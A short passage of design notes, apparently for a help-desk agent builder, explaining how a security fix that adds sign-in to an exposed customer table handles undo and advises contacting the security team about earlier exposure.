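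An ordinary "Undo" button would reopen the customer table to anyone with the link. The tool should instead save the old settings and restore them only with the table disconnected. If the fix causes errors, the builder can then get a basic help-desk agent running again within a minute. To reconnect the table without sign-in, the builder would have to go through the publish gate again, which could block the change.

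A fix can't undo what happened before it was applied. If strangers have already read customer records, turning on sign-in won't reverse that, so the card should also include an instruction to contact the security team, who can check the database's logs.
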